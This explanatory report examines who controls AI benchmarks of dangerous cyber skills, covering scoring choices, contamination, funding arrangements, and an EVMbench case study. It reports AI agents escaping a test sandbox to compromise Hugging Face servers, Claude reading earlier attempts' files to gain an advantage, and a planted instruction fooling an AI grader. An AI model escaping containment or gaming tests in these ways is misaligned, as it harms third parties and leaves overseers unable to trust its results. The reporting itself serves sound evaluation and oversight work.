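# Who controls AI benchmarks of dangerous skills when AI developers and investors help pay for them

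## What is a dual-use benchmark, and what is there to control?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks test skills that raise little concern, such as algebra or summarising a contract. Some test a dual-use capability, meaning a skill that helps both defenders and attackers. One example is troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, which could speed up vaccine research or the making of a weapon. Another is turning software flaws into working attacks. The companies that make the models often fund, staff or otherwise support these tests, so it matters who controls them.

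The vocabulary comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. An exploit is a working attack built on a vulnerability. Software makers add mitigations, which are standard defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit. One common mitigation randomises where a program's code sits in memory, so that an attacker cannot know its location in advance.

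Defenders as well as attackers write exploits. A volunteer who maintains popular software may receive far more reports of flaws than anyone could fix. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the launch announcement for a set of security products, describes maintainers sifting through thousands of reports, many of them false alarms. A working exploit settles whether a flaw is serious, but the same code can be used to break into any computer that still runs the flawed version. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of exploit writing to which three AI companies contributed, notes that exploits help defenders rate a flaw's severity, decide what to patch first and check that mitigations hold, but also lower the expertise an attacker needs.

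Attack is also easier to grade than defence, which probably helps explain why so many of these benchmarks test attack. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, points out that a working exploit shows that the attack succeeded, whereas a repair that blocks one attack may leave another open or disable the feature. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found that after AI agents had stopped the first exploit against a program, a different exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks (about 18%).

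### One task, from flaw to score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, one of which involves PicShrink, an invented program that makes thumbnails. PicShrink reserves space for a 256-character title, then copies the title from the picture file without checking its length. A longer title spills into neighbouring memory, where the program stores the address of the code it will run next. Whoever writes the title can therefore overwrite that address and take over the program.

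The model under test receives PicShrink's source code, a picture that crashes the program, and written instructions to build a picture that makes PicShrink reveal the contents of a protected file. That file holds a random string, the "flag", which an ordinary user has no permission to read. The format comes from hacking contests, where it is called capture the flag.

A model on its own only produces text, so the testers run it in a harness, software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a test. Here the harness provides a command line and a program for inspecting memory, blocks internet access and stops the attempt after two hours.

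The grader is the program, AI model or person that decides whether the tested model solved the task. PicShrink has two graders. A short program compares the submitted string with the flag, then an AI model reads through the attempt to check that the attacker got in through the title flaw and not by an easier route.

Before any of this, an expert wrote a reference answer, in this case a working exploit, to show that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct solution. Some benchmarks don't have a reference answer for every task. Wang and colleagues lacked known exploits for some ExploitGym tasks, so some of the failures they recorded may be on tasks that nobody could solve.

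The test also produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. If the model succeeds on PicShrink, the transcript contains the finished exploit and every step that led to it.

The last step is the score, which depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. If the model succeeds at PicShrink in one of three attempts, averaging gives it a third of a point, counting any success gives it a full point, and requiring success every time gives it nothing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, averages three runs and allows up to three guesses at the flag in each. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends choosing the rule by the use: "any success" where one working solution is enough, and "every time" where customers need consistency. An attacker usually needs only one working solution,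 so "any success" is usually the better fit for measuring dangerous skills.

### Five decisions

Five decisions about such a benchmark recur: who chooses the tasks and the scoring rule, who owns them, who may see the answers, who runs the models, and who approves publication. Any of them can change the published score or keep a score from being published.

The choice of scoring rule has the most obvious effect. Suppose the model captures the flag in 40 of the 100 tasks, but in 15 of those it used a flaw other than the intended one. Its score is 40% or 25%, depending on whether those 15 count, and either can be reported honestly. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags out of 898, but Wang and colleagues counted only 120 successes because they required the attack to use the intended flaw. That rule was sensible for comparing models on the same problem, but someone who wanted to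 know how much damage the model could do would care more about the 210. The choice of tasks matters as much. Most of the successful exploits in ExploitGym failed once the researchers switched the standard mitigations back on.

Grading errors can outweigh all of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. The corrections look justified, but a developer has more reason to look for faults that lower its own model's score than for faults that raise it.

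Owning a benchmark means having the right to alter its tasks, license them, refuse to license them or withdraw them. An owner that also builds models could let them practise on PicShrink and the other 99 tasks, while its competitors' models would be seeing the tasks for the first time. Even a well-meaning owner can affect scores by editing tasks. If it rewrites a confusing instruction in March, a result from February is no longer comparable with one from April unless somebody has kept track of the versions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends version labels for this reason.

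The answers to a benchmark's tasks are another thing to control. If the PicShrink exploit is on a public website, the next generation of models may see it in training and solve the task from memory. Contamination means that scores are inflated because a model saw the tasks or answers in training. The usual remedy is a holdout set of tasks or answers that the benchmark's keepers withhold from the developers of the models under test. The US standards agency NIST has built a testing programme on that principle, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Heldt and colleagues went further and used some vulnerabilities that they had reported privately and that still had no public fix. Answers can also leak during a test. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the file history from earlier attempts.

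Contamination can make a perfect score meaningless. When OpenAI ran its Astra model on ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, the model scored 100%. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a replacement from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. That was a reasonable response, and Astra did well on the new set too, but it meant that OpenAI had made the model, chosen the tasks, held the answers, run the test and announced the result.

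Whoever runs the models sets the harness and the budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and both affect scores considerably. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Beam's developer, concedes that a stronger harness would probably raise the model's results on hacking challenges. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, in hours of a human expert's work. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the firm raised the budget from two million tokens to ten million. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that two models from the spring of 2026 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks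 of the UK's AI Security Institute under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and that the institute's researchers expected the measure to become useless if they lifted the cap.

The person running the test also decides whether the model's safety blocks are on, which could change the result more than anything else in the PicShrink example. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's filters off, but OpenAI's system blocked every attempt with the default filters on. The first result shows what the model can do, and the second is closer to what an ordinary customer can get from it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which setting they used and why. Outside researchers can seldom choose the setting alone, because the developer operates the filters. They need a place in a trusted access programme, through which a developer gives approved researchers a model with fewer safety blocks. OpenAI, for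 example, runs two tiers of access for approved defenders.

Publication control is the power to approve, delay, redact or prevent the release of scores, transcripts or tasks. There are good reasons for someone to have this power. The security firm Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found flaws in real products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* omits the technical details because the flaws might still be present in systems people use. A transcript of a successful attack on PicShrink would be just as dangerous if anyone used PicShrink. But a transcript also shows whether the model cheated, the grader erred or the harness caused the model to fail. Withholding it protects the public but also prevents outsiders from checking the score, and they cannot tell which was the reason for withholding it. Unpublished scores are even harder to detect, since a developer can test its model in five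 configurations and report only one without saying anything false.

### Why these tests attract sponsors

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. That is fair for running a finished benchmark on an ordinary skill, but tests of exploit writing are expensive at nearly every stage.

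Building a cybersecurity benchmark requires people who can write exploits, and such people are scarce. Someone has to rebuild old versions of the software, confirm that each flaw works, write reference answers and check the graders. Wang and colleagues used AI models as judges, but two of the researchers still had to review 59 transcripts by hand to check whether their judgments were correct.

Testers need isolated computers. A model that is trying to break into systems with its safety blocks off should not be able to reach anyone else's machines. Testers have already got this wrong. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment at Irregular had let models reach the public internet during tests that the firm meant to isolate. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, looking for benchmark solutions, broke out of a test and compromised servers at Hugging Face,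 a company that hosts AI models and data.

Running a dual-use benchmark takes computing power. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per ExploitGym task on average, so running that model once on all 898 tasks would cost about $31,000. Three attempts at each task would give a steadier score but cost over $90,000.

A benchmark team could in principle pay for its staff, machines and computing with money from any source. But only the company that sells a commercial model can let the team switch off the model's safety filters. So a team that wants to measure the full ability of the leading models has to deal with their developers, however well funded it is.

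That makes the developer a sponsor, which here means any party that gives money or in-kind support to a benchmark and has an interest in its results. In-kind support is help other than cash, such as model credits, access to unreleased models, staff time, computing or expert review. Co-funding means that two or more sponsors support the same benchmark. Sponsors need not be AI companies. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark covering the whole path from finding a flaw to patching it, acknowledges support from the UC Noyce Initiative, a University of California research programme.

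### What developers do with the scores

Developers use the results to decide whether and how to release a model. Amazon's safety framework requires an evaluation of offensive hacking skill. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combined automated benchmarks with tests by human experts to see whether the model would let a non-expert find and exploit valuable flaws beyond what public tools already allow. OpenAI has a comparable scale, with levels called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal tests and expert judgement, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and delayed the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted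 new model* (2026).

Developers also use scores to decide what precautions to take before any single model causes alarm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's results on one set of capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and that the company responded by planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

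Developers also advertise with these benchmarks. A high score that counts as a warning in a risk assessment is a selling point to a security team. In the Daybreak announcement, OpenAI promoted a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with its results on three hacking benchmarks, and gave the ordinary GPT-5.5's results for comparison. The ordinary model scored 25.95% on ExploitGym, which corresponds to 233 of the 898 tasks. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had credited the same model with 120 tasks, or 210 by their looser count of captured flags. OpenAI did not explain the difference in the announcement. More time, a better harness or a more generous grader could each account for some of it, but readers cannot tell without the transcripts.

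## Who pays for these benchmarks, and in what form?

Money alone doesn't buy full access to the leading models, so a benchmark can depend heavily on a company that never funded it. Phrases like "backed by" and "in partnership with" obscure this dependence.

### Companies that pay directly

In the simplest arrangement, a developer builds the test itself. OpenAI did this when it replaced ExploitBench with 20 newer flaws in V8, and Anthropic published its own test, SCONE-bench, which covers attacks on blockchain programs. The developer pays its own staff, so there are no grant terms to examine. It runs its own models and needs nobody's consent to publish or withhold the results. This arrangement is also fast, which matters when a test can become too easy for new models within months.

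A developer can also share the work with an investor. OpenAI built EVMbench, another test of flaws in blockchain programs, with Paradigm, an investment firm that specialises in cryptocurrency. Paradigm has an interest in whether AI models can break the kind of software that the companies it invests in run on. But a partner might contribute cash, staff or only advice, so a joint announcement alone doesn't show that Paradigm funded EVMbench.

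Under a commission, the developer pays an outside group to write the questions. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from the research group Epoch AI. Hard mathematics raises little dual-use concern, but the case is useful because the contract for a commission determines who owns the benchmark, whereas research grants usually leave ownership with the researcher.

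### The AI Safety Fund

Developers can also pool their money in a fund that someone else distributes. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund's supporters were those four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The total is "$10 million+", but the Forum doesn't break it down by donor, so the public can't tell how much of it is company money.

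The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking experience. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the Meridian Institute said the planned board would help guide "strategy and priorities". Company experts were therefore to have a part in setting priorities from the start. Those priorities determine which proposals are worth writing, though not which ones are funded.

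The fund made its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached, without an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* listed benchmarking among the subjects and promised that the research outcomes would be available on the fund's website. It also limited the money to research on deployed versions of models, a condition that has stayed in place since.

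The call most relevant to exploit writing came that November. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on cybersecurity, asked for benchmarks and for uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. The fund wanted to know whether models could find and exploit new vulnerabilities, automate long chains of attack steps and adapt existing exploit code. It planned to give each project $350,000 to $600,000 for up to a year, and aimed to support eight to ten projects across cybersecurity and biosecurity.

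The call offered cash and does not mention model credits, early access or help with switching off safety filters. The grant would cover tests of deployed models only. This is a real limit for a test of dangerous skills, because a bad result could do the most good while a company is still deciding whether to release a model.

The fund described itself as independent of its funders and said that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. That promise covers who gets a grant, but not what happens when a grantee finds something a funder doesn't want published.

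The call required applicants to favour open-source release, and those who wanted to limit access because of possible harm or privacy had to justify it. Applicants also needed a plan for handling security-sensitive findings. Nothing in the call gives a funder a veto over publication, but only the separate grant agreement could give a grantee an enforceable right to publish, or take one away. Applicants had to confirm that they could sign this agreement, for which the fund supplied a template, and they had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy.

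In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Our mission* describes an industry-supported non-profit whose operating board consists of representatives of its member companies. In a transition notice, the AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may well help in choosing useful projects, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the fund is independent of its funders, since the organisation in charge now answers to companies whose models the grantees test. None of this is evidence that anyone has interfered with a grant, but the fund has lost the intermediary that made interference harder.

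The results of the 2024 calls came out in December 2025. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 organisations shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Judging by the project titles, about three of the 11 are mainly about cybersecurity:

- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.
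- Nemesys Insights, a company, is building an "ICS" benchmark and running a study of human uplift. In security, ICS normally means industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

Several others work on biological risks. SecureBio, for example, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The rest of the list includes monitors for deceptive AI agents and a study of sanctions among groups of AI models. Exploit writing does not appear in any title, although the Illinois project could easily include it. The subject was prominent in the call but seems to have received only a modest share of the fund, which was itself small.

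Applicants for the cybersecurity grants had to submit by January 2025, when Meridian was still in charge. The Forum had taken over by the time it announced the winners 11 months later. It said they were selected from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process" but did not name the people who chose them. It is not public whether Meridian, the Forum or an outside panel made the final decision. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

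### Irregular and FrontierCyber

Venture capitalists have put about eight times as much into a single testing company, Irregular. The Israeli firm, called Pattern Labs until 2025, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. In September 2025, it announced $80 million in funding from a group led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures (Irregular, 2025). The group also included Swish Ventures and some individual investors, among them the chief executives of the technology companies Wiz and Eon. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Sequoia invested $30 million in a first round and a wider group invested about $50 million in a second round a few weeks later.

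The investors' cash pays for growth. Irregular also reports "millions in annual revenue" from customers, including some of the companies whose models it tests. Calcalist reported contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* adds Google DeepMind and describes Irregular as "embedding directly" with these laboratories.

Irregular's influence goes beyond the tests it runs. The company says that OpenAI cited its work in the safety documents for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Anthropic and the UK government use SOLVE, Irregular's framework for scoring cybersecurity tests. Anthropic used SOLVE to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4. A benchmark that Irregular didn't build may therefore still reflect some of its judgements about what counts as difficult.

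Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in June 2026, describes the design of a benchmark that took the company six months to build. Most exploit benchmarks start from a known flaw, as the PicShrink example did. FrontierCyber instead gives the model a real system, such as a phone, a router or a database, and a goal, such as reading the phone's messages, without telling it where any flaw is. Irregular plants no flaws, so there may be none to find. The benchmark needs racks of physical devices, a way to reset each device after every attempt, and controls on what the model can reach over the network.

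Testing also needs experts, because there is no answer key. Before a test, Irregular estimates how hard each challenge is from factors such as the programming language, the defences in place and how closely other people have already examined the system, and sorts the challenges into bands from Easy to Elite. A hidden flag proves that a model has reached the goal. If the model gets only part of the way, Irregular looks for traces of its progress. In one set-up, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone and gives the model access only through the browser, which has no legitimate way to see what else is installed. If the app's name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very likely got past the browser's limits. Human reviewers interpret unclear cases, with help from an AI agent calibrated against expert grades.

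The whole design seems sensible, but it leaves a lot to Irregular's discretion. Its staff choose the systems, estimate the difficulty and decide what partial progress is worth. Outsiders would struggle to repeat a test later, because the software changes and its secret flaws become public. Irregular therefore fixes a snapshot, a dated version of the whole benchmark, and warns that scores are comparable only if the models were tested on the same snapshot at the same time. A rival laboratory that doubted a June result could not rerun the test in September and expect the same difficulty.

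Irregular's own reviewers see the results, and the makers of products with newly discovered flaws learn of those flaws through confidential disclosure. Little is public. In its launch post, Irregular described some early successes, including a model that chained several vulnerabilities to reach private information on a phone. It did not name the models, give their scores or identify anyone who had paid for the runs, but it promised a more detailed report. Help Net Security's coverage of the launch had no names or scores either. If a developer bought those tests, it may have the full results under a private contract.

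Irregular sometimes publishes results for named models. Its *Publications* page lists a December 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Irregular's internal benchmarks, which found strong performance on well-defined technical tasks and weaker performance on attacks with many stages. But there is no public account of how Irregular decides what to publish, or of what its customers can stop it from saying.

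A company that AI developers pay to test their models has reasons to be strict. Developers buy outside tests partly to reassure other people, and a test that made every client look good would soon reassure nobody. But the client decides whether to hire the company again. Financial auditors face the same conflict because the firms they audit pay them, but a listed company that drops its auditor has to find another and tell its shareholders. An AI developer could give a tester less work and most people would never know.

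### Public money

A government institute pays its staff from taxes, so neither a developer nor an investor has to approve its budget. The UK's AI Security Institute, the best-known example in cybersecurity, runs its own tests and gives away some of the tools. Its *Inspect Cyber* announced software for creating and running tests of AI agents' hacking skills, because teams had been rewriting the same set-up code for each new benchmark. Taxpayers are therefore giving in-kind support to anybody who builds such a test.

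The AI Security Institute also gives grants through its Challenge Fund. It assigns a member of staff to help shortlisted applicants finish their proposals, and it normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. These are ordinary precautions with public money, but they give the funder a say in the design and a way to stop paying partway through.

AI developers also help fund some government programmes. The institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, has £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI, and Microsoft is also a partner. This money is for alignment research, not benchmarks, so it doesn't show that OpenAI pays for the institute's hacking tests. The project's terms are more open than those of most private arrangements. DSIT, the government department responsible for the institute,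 has published its standard grant agreement, but warns that grantees funded by a partner may have to sign a different one.

### Model access as funding

Academics usually have less money than any of these organisations, and support in kind matters most to them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, shows how valuable it can be. Lee and Brumley both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley is also at the security company Bugcrowd. Anthropic gave them credits to run its models and, under a "collaboration agreement", access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. They report that Anthropic had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. They don't report any cash from Anthropic, so "supported in kind" is more accurate than "funded".

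The value of the credits is easy to estimate, because Lee and Brumley published the average cost of a run, meaning one attempt by one model at one flaw. For Mythos Preview it was $203.93. They counted three runs for each of the 41 flaws:

41 flaws × 3 runs × $203.93 ≈ $25,000

That pays for testing one model under one condition. They also tested a condition in which the harness guided the model with reminders during the run, which cost more. The table lists these figures beside some from ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues made one attempt at each of 898 tasks.

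| Benchmark | Model and condition | Average cost per run | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview | $203.93 | 123 | about $25,100 |
| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview, with coaching | $298.59 | 123 | about $36,700 |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | $51.40 | 123 | about $6,300 |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own coding tool | $10 | 123 | about $1,200 |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 898 | about $31,000 |
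| ExploitGym | Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 898 | about $19,500 |

ExploitBench cost more than the table suggests, because Lee and Brumley collected five runs per flaw for the four Anthropic models and kept two of them aside as a check on reliability. At the published averages, five runs of all four models under both conditions come to about $137,000. The other five models, from OpenAI, Google and three Chinese companies, cost about $25,000 in total, and Lee and Brumley do not say who paid for those. A single condition for Mythos Preview cost about as much as all the runs of those five models.

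These are estimates of what the credits were worth to the researchers. Giving $137,000 in credits presumably costs Anthropic less than writing a cheque for $137,000, since it pays for the computing and not the retail price. Credits are attractive to a developer for that reason, and because the recipient can spend them only on the developer's own models.

The table also shows how much the cost depends on technical choices. GPT-5.5 cost a fifth as much per run in OpenAI's own coding tool as in the researchers' plain harness. Lee and Brumley also found that sending requests directly to the developers instead of through a reseller halved the cost without changing the scores. The saving came from the developers' lower charge for text that a model has recently processed.

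At these prices, money starts to affect what a benchmark measures. GPT-5.5 hit ExploitGym's two-hour limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so Wang and colleagues wanted to see what the models could do with six hours. Because of the cost, they limited the longer test to Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models whose experiments Anthropic had run. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. GPT-5.5 never got the extra four hours, although it had run out of time more often than Mythos Preview. This could have happened without anyone intending it, but readers know more about the models for which help with running the experiments was available. The ExploitGym paper has no funding statement, and the support it describes is all in kind: comments on the design, access to models and help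 with some of the runs.

A team with a big enough grant could buy the same tokens that credits provide, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview managed to run code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41 flaws. Among the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw, and only in OpenAI's coding tool. If Anthropic hadn't agreed to give access to Mythos Preview, Lee and Brumley would have had only one complete exploit to report, and AI would have looked much less capable in May 2026 than it was.

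The AI Safety Fund could not have filled that gap, even though its largest cybersecurity grant, $600,000, would have paid for more than 20 rounds of Mythos Preview at $25,000 each. The fund pays only for research on deployed models, and no grant could have made Anthropic provide an undeployed one.

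## What do AI developers and investors gain from building a benchmark together?

A developer contributes model credits and early access to a benchmark, and an investor contributes its experts' time. Both presumably expect something in return. OpenAI and Paradigm released EVMbench on 18 February 2026 and publicly explained why they had built it. Several outside groups then checked the work, so it is possible to compare the partners' aims with the test they produced.

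### Smart contracts

EVMbench covers attacks on smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out by its own rules, without a bank or administrator. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) is the software that runs these programs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), open-source smart contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion.

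Mistakes in smart contracts are expensive. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* (2026) points out that contracts are permanent once deployed, and that stolen money is usually lost because nobody can reverse the transactions.

Blockchains are convenient for testers. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that every computer that starts from the same state and processes the same transactions gets the same result. A tester can therefore set up a private copy of a blockchain, let a model attack it, and replay the attack exactly. Grading is also easy, because the tester only has to check whether the money moved.

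### Three ways to test one flaw

Suppose a contract called Jar holds people's coins. When a customer with 10 coins withdraws them, Jar checks the balance, sends the 10 coins and then sets the balance to zero. On Ethereum the customer can be a contract too, and receiving coins can run its code. An attacker writes that code to request another withdrawal immediately. Jar hasn't yet set the balance to zero, so it sends another 10 coins, and this repeats until Jar is empty. Security researchers call this reentrancy.

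EVMbench could use Jar in three modes. In detect mode, the model reads the code and writes an audit report. Its score is recall, the share of the flaws documented by human auditors that the report also identifies. OpenAI's GPT-5 judges which findings match. If the auditors had found three flaws in Jar and the model reported one of them along with five false alarms, it would score one third. The false alarms would not lower its score, and a real flaw that the auditors had missed would not raise it, because OpenAI has no reliable way to tell such a flaw from a false alarm. OpenAI also calculates a version of the score that weights findings by the rewards auditors received for them. Cantina, a security company, calculated that the ten best-paid vulnerabilities account for about 73% of the total reward, so this version depends mostly on a few findings.

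In patch mode, the model has to change the code so that the attack fails and Jar's original tests still pass. The model could do this by moving the line that sets the balance to zero before the payment. In exploit mode, the model has to empty Jar on a private blockchain. A program replays the model's transactions and checks the balances, with partial credit for taking some of the money.

The modes use different numbers of vulnerabilities, because not every flaw comes with code that testers can run. These were the figures at launch:

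| Mode | Vulnerabilities | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

### Who did the work

Most of the vulnerabilities came from Code4rena, which runs contests where independent auditors look for flaws in a project's code. OpenAI added several from the security audit of Tempo, a new blockchain for payments. OpenAI says it adapted existing attack code where there was any and wrote the rest by hand. It also wrote the graders for exploit mode and tried to cheat them, so it could close loopholes before a model found them.

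Paradigm provided experts to check the quality of the tasks, and OpenAI also had AI agents check them. According to Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench*, every task comes with a reference answer. Exploit tasks run on Anvil, a blockchain simulator in Foundry, a free toolkit Paradigm develops. These contributions are all in kind. Neither company announced a cash contribution or explained which of them made the final decision on disputed tasks.

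Accounts differ on the role of a third participant, the security firm OtterSec. Peng and colleagues list it with OpenAI and Paradigm as a creator of EVMbench, but Paradigm thanks it only for help with the "frontend", the part of the software that users see. OpenAI credits only Paradigm. OtterSec probably didn't choose or grade the tasks.

### How the scores held up

The text of OpenAI's announcement gave scores only for exploit mode and only for OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored more than twice as high as GPT-5, which was about six months older. The text didn't mention that Anthropic's Claude was better at finding flaws. OpenAI didn't hide this result, though, since The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported it at launch.

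Peng and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, reran the detect and exploit modes between 28 February and 8 March 2026, using the same tasks and graders but more combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.6 again led in detection, with 47.5%. The order changed in exploit mode, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 49.7% in its best run, over 22 points below OpenAI's figure.

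OpenAI could hardly have included Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released the day before EVMbench. But Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI did test, also beat GPT-5.3-Codex in the rerun. This may be because OpenAI knows how to get the best results from its own model. It may also be chance, because Peng and colleagues ran most combinations only once and exploit mode has only 24 vulnerabilities. In their results, GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on its lowest reasoning setting, 16.7% on the next and 29.2% on the highest, which looks a lot like noise.

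OpenAI mostly ran each model in its maker's harness, for example Claude in Claude Code. Peng and colleagues found that OpenCode, an open-source harness, scored 1.7 to 5 points higher than the makers' harnesses in five of six comparisons. They also tested the AI judge, GPT-5, because a developer whose model grades its competitors' reports could tilt the result even by accident. GPT-5 accepted all 120 correct findings and 3 of 120 incorrect ones. It also accepted 4 of 120 incorrect findings that came with a planted instruction claiming they were right. These errors are too few to change the results much.

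Contamination is a bigger problem. About 36 of the 40 audits in EVMbench date from before August 2025, so the auditors' published reports could have been in the newest models' training data. OpenAI cut off internet access during the test, but that doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers. OpenAI knew how serious this could be. Five days after releasing EVMbench, it announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it was giving up that coding benchmark, which it had helped to create, and contamination was one of its main reasons.

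Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts that took place after the release of every model they tested, so the models could not have seen them in training. They gave five agents a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before each theft and up to six hours to make a profit. The agents failed in all 110 attempts, although the best model had spotted 65% of the flaws in a separate detection test. This result counts against OpenAI and Paradigm's conclusion that finding a flaw is the main obstacle. However, the test was harder than EVMbench, because the agents had to gather the state of the blockchain and prepare the tokens themselves. The models also date from February 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

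Peng and colleagues concluded that AI agents can't replace human auditors. That conclusion suits BlockSec, which sells security services, much as OpenAI's optimism suits its own business. The researchers published their data and scripts, so anyone who doubts their motives can check the work.

### The audit and the missing vulnerabilities

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts and maintains a widely used library of contract code, published a review of EVMbench on 2 March. To avoid contaminated tasks, its researchers focused on audits from after August 2025. They found at least four vulnerabilities, all from Tempo, that EVMbench listed as valid and highly severe but that, in their view, nobody could exploit.

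One was a supposed case of reentrancy. Like Jar, the Tempo contract pays before it updates its records, so an attacker can ask for a second payment during the first. But Jar sets the balance to zero, while the Tempo contract subtracts the amount withdrawn. If an attacker with 10 shares withdraws them twice, the contract subtracts 10 from 10 and then 10 from zero. Since version 0.8 of Solidity, the language of these contracts, a subtraction that would go below zero cancels the entire transaction, including both payments.

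The same safeguard rules out another of the four, which relied on a subtraction wrapping round to a huge number. In the third, the attacker was supposed to reuse a signed payment voucher on a different network, but the contract uses OpenZeppelin's code to tie each signature to one network. In the fourth, the attacker was supposed to cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails.

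These objections are specific enough for anyone who can read the code to check. If the answer key is wrong, a model in detect mode loses points for correctly judging the Tempo code safe and gains them for reporting a plausible but false flaw. Four vulnerabilities out of 120 are worth 3.3 percentage points. In the rerun by Peng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 led by 12 vulnerabilities, so removing four could not have changed which model came first. But the configurations ranked sixth to thirteenth were within three vulnerabilities of each other, so their order could easily change.

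OpenZeppelin also has a commercial interest, since it earns money from audits and ended its review by hinting at its own AI security products. It praised EVMbench as a valuable contribution. It checked only part of the dataset, so the true number of errors could be higher.

At some point OpenAI revised its announcement, which still carries the date of 18 February. TechInformed and others had reported the original figures, so it is possible to compare the two:

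| | At launch | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 120 | 117 |
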